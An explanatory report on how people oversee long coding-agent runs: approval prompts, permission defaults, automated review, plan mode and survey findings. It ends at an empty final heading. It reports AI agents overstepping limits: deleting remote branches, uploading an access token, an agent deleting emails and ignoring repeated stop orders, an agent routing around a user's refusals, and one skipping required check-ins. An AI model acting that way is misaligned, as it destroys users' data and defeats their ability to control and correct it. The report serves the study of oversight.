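# Human oversight of long autonomous agent runs: attention limits, alert fatigue and falling intervention rates

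## How a long agent run works and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task on its own, using software tools over many steps. People oversee agents by limiting, checking, stopping and correcting them. Much of agents' work is programming, in which they read a project's files, change them, run commands and send the result to a shared server. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and attributed nearly half to software engineering.

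The usual safeguard for such agents has been the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or deny an action before it happens. An agent can now take more than a hundred actions between human messages, and a person who has to approve each one must stay at the screen throughout. During 2026, Anthropic and Cursor, which make coding agents, changed their products so that software checks most risky actions by default. Researchers and companies disagree about what people should still check and when.

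### The agent cycle

A language model only produces text, so it needs an ordinary program around it to act on a computer. The two together make up the agent. The program sends the model the person's message and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command or replacing some lines in a file. The program carries out the call and returns the output, which might be the contents of a file or an error message. The model then makes the next call, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or a question, or the person interrupts.

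Every call passes through the program, so the program can enforce permission rules. Anthropic says this is how its coding agent, Claude Code, enforces them, while written instructions only influence what the model attempts.

A turn is the work an agent does between a human message and its next stop. A run is a whole task, made of one or more turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each turn averaged around ten actions, though some had over a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so a person reading an approval prompt is usually looking at a command the agent chose.

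### One task in ten tool calls

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the dates on invoices for overseas customers and to push the fix, that is, to upload it to the server that the team shares. The project is under version control, software that stores earlier states of the files so that people can restore them. The run might go like this:

| Call | Action | Reversible? | Trace in the finished code |
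|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the project for the code that prints dates | Changes nothing | None |
| 2 | Read a settings file that also contains a password | Changes nothing, but the password has gone to the model's provider | None |
| 3 | Edit the date code | Yes, through version control | The edit |
| 4 | Install a new time-zone package from the internet | Partly: removing the package does not reverse what its installer did | One line in the list of packages |
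| 5 | Run the tests, which fail | Usually nothing to reverse | None |
| 6 | Delete a local test database that looks out of date | No: version control never held a copy | None |
| 7 | Create a fresh test database | Yes | None |
| 8 | Edit one test | Yes, through version control | The edit |
| 9 | Run the tests again, which pass | Usually nothing to reverse | None |
| 10 | Push the code to the shared server | Partly: colleagues or other systems may already have fetched it | The pushed version |

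Most of these calls are harmless, but calls 2, 4, 6 and 10 deserve a second look. Two of those four leave no trace in the code.

Anthropic draws similar lines in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that allows file reads and edits inside the project without a check, since version control makes the edits reviewable, but blocks mass deletion, overwriting shared history and sending internal data outside. Package installation is harder to classify. The design allows packages that the project already lists, but when the feature launched, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected that a listed package without a fixed version can still bring in tampered code, as had happened that morning with a package called LiteLLM.

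Anthropic's internal incident log contains real cases worse than the invented deletion in call 6. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) on a remote server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

Anthropic had its model Claude classify tool calls made through its programming interface and estimated that 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same rate held for coding sessions of about forty actions, roughly one irreversible action would occur in every three sessions. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different groups of users.

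### Five points at which a person can act

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. They cite earlier interviews in which Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time and review afterwards. Salerno and colleagues mainly study a fifth form, the approval of single actions.

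Before the run begins, the developer can set limits with a sandbox or standing rules. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach. A standing rule is a permission set in advance for a type of action: allow, ask or never. With network access off, the agent could not have installed the package or made the push without further permission. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a list of hidden files for the company's code editor, and such a list could have kept the password out of call 2. The database is inside the project folder, where the agent needs write access, so only a rule about deletion would protect it, and the developer would have had to think of that beforehand.

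The developer can also ask for a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source until the person accepts it. The person can edit the plan or ask the agent to revise it. Here the plan would probably include the new package, and the developer could reject it before work began. The plan would not include deleting the database, because the agent considers that only after the tests fail at call 5.

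Requiring approval for individual actions would catch the deletion if the developer gets a prompt and reads it, but products differ in when they prompt. Claude Code's manual mode prompts before most edits, commands and network access, which could mean eight prompts for this task. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands inside the project folder without approval by default, so it would prompt for the installation and the push but could run the deletion without prompting. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, normally requires approval for the standard deletion command, but Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that commands in a sandbox can bypass that rule.

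Watching the run requires no prompts. The developer sees the calls as they appear, stops the agent and types a correction. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 69.2% said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents this way. This works well for a mistake that builds up over several steps, such as an edit to the wrong part of the program. It does little about call 6, because the file is gone by the time its name appears on the screen.

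The remaining step is to review the result, often as a pull request, which is a proposed code change that colleagues examine before merging it into the project. The reviewer sees the two edits and the new line in the package list, but the password and the deleted database appear only in the run's log. In the same survey, 73.9% said that they review an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% that they check its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. These figures are self-reported and may overstate how much people check.

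An agent may also stop to ask the person a question. Some newer settings make this less frequent too. Claude Code's auto mode nudges the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, and VS Code's Autopilot answers blocking questions automatically.

### Permission modes and their changing defaults

Current coding agents offer four kinds of permission mode, though their names vary. The strictest mode asks a person for approval before nearly every action that changes something. A second mode runs commands on an allow-list without asking and prompts for the rest. In a third, another AI model reviews the riskier tool calls and allows them, blocks them or passes them to a person. The loosest mode runs everything without prompts, though some barriers may remain. In Claude Code, for example, a rule that forbids an action still applies.

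The default matters because many people never change it, and in 2026 two products switched theirs from manual approval to automated review. Claude Code still required manual approval by default in February. Anthropic introduced auto mode, its version of automated review, as an option in March and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions on 14 August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave as one reason that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which suggested that many were clicking without reading. By late 2026 the default covered interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, but organisations with Anthropic's configuration for health data start in manual mode, as do runs that scripts launch with no mode set.

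Cursor moved earlier and faster. On 22 May 2026 it withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users, though they can still get the same behaviour by using an empty allow-list. A week later it made Auto-review, its automated reviewer, the recommended default. The interface also makes it easy for existing users to switch. According to a reply in the user-forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, the approval card for a terminal command includes a ticked box that enables Auto-review, so anyone who clicks "Run" without unticking it changes mode. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on dedicated machines, never ask for approval.

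OpenAI had less to change because, by default, Codex could already read, edit and run commands inside the working folder in August 2025 (*Sandbox & approvals*, 2025). Under the same arrangement in 2026, the agent needs permission to edit outside the folder or use the network, and the request goes to the user by default (*Agent approvals & security*). OpenAI added an automated reviewer in April 2026 but kept it optional. In September the Chinese edition of its permissions page, *权限*, still recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop app users had to enable automated review in the settings before they could choose it.

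The sandbox removes most of the prompts under this default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have stopped for a person under manual approval. The ratio depends on the work and the configuration, according to the paper.

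VS Code is the most conservative of the four. GitHub (2026) announced a choice of permission levels for each session in the editor's March and early April releases, and manual permissions were still the default in late 2026. The new version that Techzine described in June as enabling Autopilot "by default for all users" made the option available to everyone, but sessions did not start in it. However, VS Code gives full auto-approval to sessions that work on a separate copy of the project. The manual default can be tiresome. A reporter for Visual Studio Magazine (2026) had to approve actions nine times in one small test and 13 times in another.

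An agent that asks for human approval by default can therefore prompt a person for almost every change or for about one action in fourteen. Comparisons between products or years need to account for this difference.

### Run time and task length

A claim that an agent works "for hours" can refer to how long the agent runs by the clock (run time) or how long the same task would take a person (task length).

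METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes widely cited figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on how long people take to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's file put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours as of October 2026 and had no figures for several newer models, so the published figures probably understate what the strongest agents can do. They may also overstate what the listed models can do, because reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

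In Anthropic's data from early January 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Accounts from later in the year describe longer work but do not measure it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes sessions that last for hours or run in parallel, and Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents working overnight.

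The two quantities create different burdens for oversight. The invoice task might take a developer two hours and the agent five minutes. Someone overseeing the run would have to watch for five minutes, and the number of prompts they might face depends on the number of risky calls. But at the end they would have closer to two hours' worth of work to understand, and a faster agent wouldn't reduce that.

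One view is that people should keep approving consequential actions, meaning those that are dangerous or hard to reverse, even if they stop approving the rest. Another is that people should let the agent run, monitor its progress and step in when something needs correcting. A third is that software should do the routine checking, by enforcing limits and reviewing actions, while people set the rules and decide the few cases the software passes to them.

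## The view that a person should keep approving consequential actions

Researchers who take this view want a person to keep deciding whether an agent may do something dangerous or hard to reverse, under conditions that allow a real decision. They accept that developers often click through today's approval prompts without reading them, which they blame on the design of the prompts and the working conditions around them.

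### Why a person should decide

Developers cannot fully test an agent before they release it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents choose their own steps across many different uses, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers, and they think most organisations that use agents could not afford reliable coverage. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs. A check afterwards comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as the deletion of the test database in the invoice example.

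The user also knows things about the task that the agent does not. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace and asking it to change one project. The agent changed others too. It stayed within its permissions, so a sandbox with the same limits would not have stopped it. A second model could compare each action with the instructions, but it would have to guess what the developer had left out.

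Another argument for requiring approval is accountability. If an agent deletes a customer's records and nobody approved the deletion, the blame could fall on the developer who set the task, the employer or the company that made the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites the concern that responsibility becomes harder to trace as agents act more independently. An approval at least identifies a person who decided. But this argument only works if that person understood the request, because otherwise they take the blame for a choice they did not really make.

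### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues accept that a human in the loop often fails, and they attribute this partly to how current products present the work. The user has to supervise the agent while doing their own job. To answer an approval prompt well, they need to remember what the agent has done, follow its plan and foresee what the next command will do, while new output appears faster than they can read it. The agent has also already made its choice when the prompt appears, and people are more likely to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own opinion.

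Another cause develops over months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Developers who rarely write code get less practice at judging it, and beginners may never learn how. Mitchell and colleagues also cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts would miss the deleted database, because the deletion was not in the plan and the tests passed.

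Training could then make the problem worse. Companies train and evaluate models partly on how users respond to them. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the company counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next user less careful. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential". They infer it from research on related problems, such as chatbots that flatter their users, and do not measure it in coding agents.

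Their evidence on lost skills is also fairly thin for the weight they put on it. Much of it comes from other settings, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and some consists of blog and forum posts by frustrated users. But the criticism of current products doesn't depend on a long-term loss of skill. A developer who has kept their skills can still misjudge a command that appears without its context.

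### Designing for the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues propose treating human attention as scarce and designing the agent to ask for fewer approvals. The agent's developer would fix in advance which actions need a person's consent. Software would check whatever doesn't require judgement, and the agent would present related changes together after finishing a sensible unit of work.

People who hold this view want the product to slow the user down when a consequential action comes up. It might ask the user to record their own view before showing the agent's recommendation, or offer several options instead of only yes or no. It might also ask a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" In the invoice task, the agent could offer to rename the old database instead of deleting it. A developer asked to name the assumption behind approving the deletion (that nobody needs the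 data) might realise that they had never checked it.

Someone who returns to a run after twenty minutes also needs help finding out what the agent has done and what it is trying to do now. Mitchell and colleagues call for interfaces that help people regain this understanding during and after a run, though they describe these interfaces in less detail than the methods for slowing people down. They suggest comparing the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, because the summary can be wrong.

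The organisations that deploy agents would have to change how people work:

- Training would teach overseers which errors to expect and how to notice their own fatigue.
- Regular work without AI would maintain the skills needed to judge an agent's output.
- Breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts on long runs would mean that no one person had to stay alert throughout.
- Managers would stop rewarding sheer volume of output, and would give approval to someone who does not benefit from a quick yes.

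The last of these proposals conflicts with the argument about intent. A separate approver has less reason to approve actions without checking them, but also knows less about what the user wanted. A developer who works alone also has nobody to rotate with.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an organisation could test its oversight by planting known errors in an agent's output and seeing whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who missed one would take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The organisation could also look for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, which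 gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such systems. They drew the proposals from earlier research and some ideas of their own, and have not tested the combination on people who supervise agents.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while the user of an agent has to decide whether to authorize an action partway through a plan. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it.

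Mitchell and colleagues disagree with those who think better explanations and logs will be enough. They accept that these help, but argue that tired people don't study explanations, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can supply rest or missing expertise. Their argument has some support from the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

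The most ambitious objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take, and that an agent flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will sometimes fail them. Training on users' preferences won't prevent these failures either if the users were too tired to judge. None of these replies addresses the possibility that another model could check actions better than a tired person. Mitchell and colleagues propose automated checks, but only to supplement human review.

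### Limits on autonomy itself

A stronger form of the view is that people should not give an agent more autonomy than they can oversee. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much control the user gives up and argue that the risks to people grow as control is given up. At the top level, the agent can write and run new code, so it can cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee. They recommend building semi-autonomous agents instead, with clear boundaries and a reliable way for people to override them. They argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can), which its supporters sometimes assume would have to be fully autonomous.

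Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports human control, but it also shows that people need other sources to compare, which a developer lacks when they see only the agent's command and the agent's own explanation.

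Read literally, the paper's definition of full autonomy covers the coding agents that developers use every day, since these write and run code. Its conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is also hard to reconcile with its analysis, which finds that assistance and efficiency may improve as autonomy increases. The paper is more useful for its test of individual permissions, which says that an agent should not be given a permission if nobody can follow what it does with it.

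The same paper warns that actions which look safe individually can combine to cause harm. This is a good reason to limit what an agent can access, but it is also a weakness of approving actions one at a time, because a person could correctly judge each request harmless and still approve a harmful sequence.

### What European law requires

The European Union has written a duty of human oversight into its AI Act. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

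- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

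Article 14 does not generally require approval before each action. A person who watches a run and can stop it might satisfy the article, so it also fits the view that people should monitor agents and step in when needed. Its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, comes closest to an approval prompt. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

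The duty covers fewer systems than its wording might suggest, and it does not apply yet. High-risk systems include the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that corrects invoice dates would not normally qualify, but one that screens job applicants might. Article 14 was due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the amended wording reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

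Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has long criticized rules like this. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. One practical reason, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers have many cases to review and little time. The same assumption has spread in the United States. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in new rules for government AI.

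The AI Act partly meets Green's objection. It mentions automation bias, and it addresses the overseer's circumstances by requiring training and support. However, being aware of a bias does not remove it, and neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Green wrote about government algorithms, so his evidence does not settle whether developers can judge an agent's commands. Researchers have since measured catch rates for approval prompts directly.

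### How developers decide on a prompt

Of the 115 people in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% said that they skim them, and 20.6% said that they approve by default; some gave more than one answer. Most look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they did not expect (63.6%). Their willingness to agree depends on what the agent wants to do and where:

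| Request or circumstance | Usual response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Isolated or controlled environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited access | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request that does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
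| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These rules of thumb are reasonable but can conflict. Call 2 of the invoice task only reads a file, and almost everyone is more comfortable with reading. But the file contains a password, which many of the same people would refuse to share. Unless the prompt mentions the password, the developer is likely to apply the wrong rule. The answers are also self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues recruited the volunteers through professional contacts and social media.

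People who hold this view recommend that permission prompts show whether the user can reverse the action, and how. Requests for actions that are hard to reverse could carry a stronger warning or need a second confirmation. For a database, the prompt could warn that version control has no copy. Software can check that easily, but it will often be unable to tell whether an action on somebody else's server is reversible.

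Salerno and colleagues also want tools to highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent used, instead of simply displaying more information. Among respondents, 57.9% asked for a lasting record and 56.1% asked for finer control over permissions.

It should also be clear how much a refusal covers. One interviewee who was debugging with Codex refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued in another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Agents normally look for another route when a user blocks one, and often the user wants them to. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest separate choices for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user could forbid the agent to read a password file, or forbid it to attempt anything that requires the password.

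Their last recommendation is that a tool that learns from past decisions should not treat a series of approvals as a wish to stop being asked, because developers told the researchers that they approve familiar requests out of habit or because a deadline is close.

### An agent that learns when to ask

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a prototype coding agent that uses a developer's decisions to learn when to ask for approval. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected came up.

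Hedwig, as they call the agent, enforces fixed rules first, such as a ban on changing files in a particular folder. A small statistical model then scores each remaining action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it involves security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The model is a logistic regression: it multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b* and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

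score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for the developer to inspect afterwards, and those below 0.20 prompted a request for approval. Hedwig adjusts the weights after each decision. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make it less likely to request approval for that file, and three refusals on a more sensitive file make it more likely to do so there. The developer can inspect what Hedwig has learned and withdraw trust from one part of the project.

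In a small evaluation, Shukla and colleagues had Hedwig complete two routine programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They gave Hedwig the decision history of a simulated developer, either cautious or permissive, and gave Claude Code the same preferences in written instructions. Another model judged that four of the operations required a check-in for the cautious developer and that none did for the permissive one.

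| Simulated developer | Agent | Check-ins | Required check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None required | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None required | 0 |

Claude Code missed two changes that its instructions explicitly told it to ask about, which illustrates that written instructions can be an unreliable control. But each setup was run only once, without real developers, and only Hedwig began with a history of decisions. The count also left out Claude Code's standard permission prompts, which appear regardless of the instructions.

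Hedwig does not yet take reversibility into account, so in the wide middle band an irreversible deletion could go ahead and the developer would learn of it only afterwards. It also learns from approvals in the way that Salerno and colleagues warn against. In the evaluation, Hedwig took an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts according to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite, and 97% according to Anthropic's August announcement. At either rate, a typical user might pass the 90% threshold whether they trusted the agent or had stopped reading the prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help it tell the difference, but the evaluation did not include a developer who approves out of fatigue.

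## The view that people should let the agent run and step in when needed

People who take this view think someone can oversee an agent without approving its steps, as long as they can see what it is doing and stop or redirect it when something goes wrong. Anthropic argued for this in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which described effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

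### The case against approving every step

One argument for this view is that the number of approvals grows with the number of steps, so step-by-step supervision is hardest on the long tasks where an agent saves the most work. Anthropic also found that experienced Claude Code users let more actions run without approval but interrupt the agent more often, and took this as a sign that they were still supervising it, but in a different way.

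Anthropic concluded that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that lawmakers should focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already allows this approach.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, and fewer prompts make the agent more pleasant to use. The company concedes that programming is an unusually easy case. A developer can run the code, compare it with the previous version and review it before release. In medicine or law, checking an agent's work may take much more effort, and a person who lets the agent run is less likely to recognise a mistake.

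### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All 17 used agents at work at least once a week, and 12 used them daily. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 developers, because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after a run, and the researchers acknowledge that these questions partly shaped the four forms of oversight they describe.

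The first form of control is set before the agent runs. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another developer constantly maintained a file of instructions describing the project for the agent. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over what the agent did.

Joint planning came next. When one developer could not get a good plan from the agent, they wrote the central code themselves and gave it to the agent to build on. Others split a large task into small pieces they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision in one place and, hours later, a conflicting one elsewhere.

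The developers rarely monitored runs live. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer said they would stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again, because correcting it partway through did not get it back on track.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer's understanding of the code. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

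These developers let their agents run, but they put most of their effort into the start and end of each run and rarely stepped in during it. This is compatible with the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which most respondents said they interrupt agents, since a developer can interrupt now and then without watching closely. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest there was usually little to watch. On production software, the developers mostly gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less, and only a few described runs of 15 to 25 minutes. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to how people supervise an agent for several hours. Agents have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so some complaints about their reliability may be out of date.

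To keep up with reviewing, the developers trusted plans and passing tests, skimmed summaries, and relied on the agent in subjects they did not know. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts a necessary adaptation, because agents produce more output than anyone can read. But each shortcut also removes a chance to notice that something has gone wrong, and people must notice a problem before they can step in.

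### Reviewing a plan instead of a command

A plan is usually easier for the user to judge than a command, because it shows the intended result rather than how the agent will carry out one step. A developer who cannot follow a database command can still see that a plan would change the invoices of domestic customers as well as overseas ones. The plan also lists related steps together, so the user has some chance of spotting steps that look harmless individually but are harmful in combination. If the user disagrees, only the plan needs rewriting, because the agent has not changed anything yet.

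Planning is not worth the time for every task. xAI's *Plan Mode*, which describes a similar feature in the company's coding agent, recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and suggests skipping it for obvious bug fixes and renaming.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. That may be right, but users often reject a plan just to refine it. The option in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", and according to Anthropic's documentation, the user then tells the agent what to change. A developer who asked for one revision of every plan and accepted the second version would have a 50% rejection rate without ever abandoning a plan. The 39% rate could therefore reflect ordinary back-and-forth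 over details.

Plans also give reviewers more to disagree with. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, whereas people tend to ask for a plan when the task is large or unclear. A rejection rate also doesn't measure whether users rejected the bad plans and accepted the good ones. A fair test would plant similar faults in plans and commands and compare how many reviewers caught in each. The announcement reports such a test only for commands.

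A plan can also leave things out, such as the deletion of the test database in the invoice example. One developer in the interviews looked at the plan and the result but did not care what the agent did in between, which is when the deletion happened in the example. Another developer complained that a high-level plan produces high-level code, in which the agent has guessed the details.

In Claude Code, accepting a plan also sets the permission mode for the work that follows. The first option normally accepts the plan and starts auto mode, and the second accepts it but keeps manual approval of edits. Someone who picks the first option gives up most of the approval prompts that might have revealed a departure from the plan.

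### When the agent stops itself

An agent can also hand control back without being interrupted, by asking a question and waiting for the answer. Anthropic trains its models to do this when a task is ambiguous and counts it as a form of oversight. This suits people who want to let agents run, because they do not have to be watching when a problem comes up.

Anthropic compared how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification with how often people interrupted it in 500,000 sessions. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more as tasks became harder, but their interruptions increased more slowly and were less frequent than the agent's questions.

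Anthropic then had Claude sort a sample of stops and interruptions by reason. These were the most common in each group:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
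| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was to request approval before an action. Most of the others were to ask what the user wanted or to get information the agent lacked. These questions are useful, but they mainly protect against doing the wrong task, and only incidentally against doing something dangerous. The same is true of many human interruptions, some of which happened because the person already had what they needed.

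The number of stops does not show whether they came at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong points, and that features such as plan mode may affect the count. An agent with a reassuring number of stops could have asked three questions about the format of the invoice dates and then deleted the database without asking, because it was not uncertain about the deletion. A better measure would start from a list of the moments when the agent should have stopped, then count how many of them it stopped at and how many of its questions were unnecessary. Shukla and colleagues did this for Hedwig, but with only 11 operations.

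The count also depends on the product. Anthropic published these figures before it introduced auto mode, which discourages such questions, so they may overstate how often the agent stops under the current default.

### Noticing in time

A person who plans to step in has to notice the problem, work out what is happening and stop the agent before the damage becomes permanent. Each step takes longer for someone who has been doing other work and has lost track of the run. A long series of small mistakes leaves more time to step in than a single deletion, which may take less than a second and be over before anyone can react.

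In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, described noticing a problem with an agent as it happened and being unable to stop it. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her home computer and took instructions through a messaging app. According to her account, which Willison reproduces, she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's text limit. Compaction removed her instruction not to act.

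The screenshots show that her attention helped little. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and then to stop again in capital letters. The agent kept running commands to clear out everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Afterwards, the agent reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails (quoted in Landymore, *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*). Some accounts made the loss sound larger. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told the Mobile World Congress that the agent had deleted the entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The agent used Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so much of the damage may have been reversible.

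Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the case that a program may not enforce an instruction given in ordinary language, and that a person may intervene too late once an agent is running. Yue's request to wait for confirmation was only text in the conversation, so compaction could remove it, whereas a rule enforced by the program would have survived. Her orders to stop seem to have failed for a similar reason, because the program did not recognise them as commands to end the run.

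Yue had also learned to trust the agent on an inbox that was too small to trigger the failure. She called this a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after weeks of success. Developers who supervise an agent less closely as it earns their trust run the same risk whenever they give it a longer task.

### Alarms, pauses and undo

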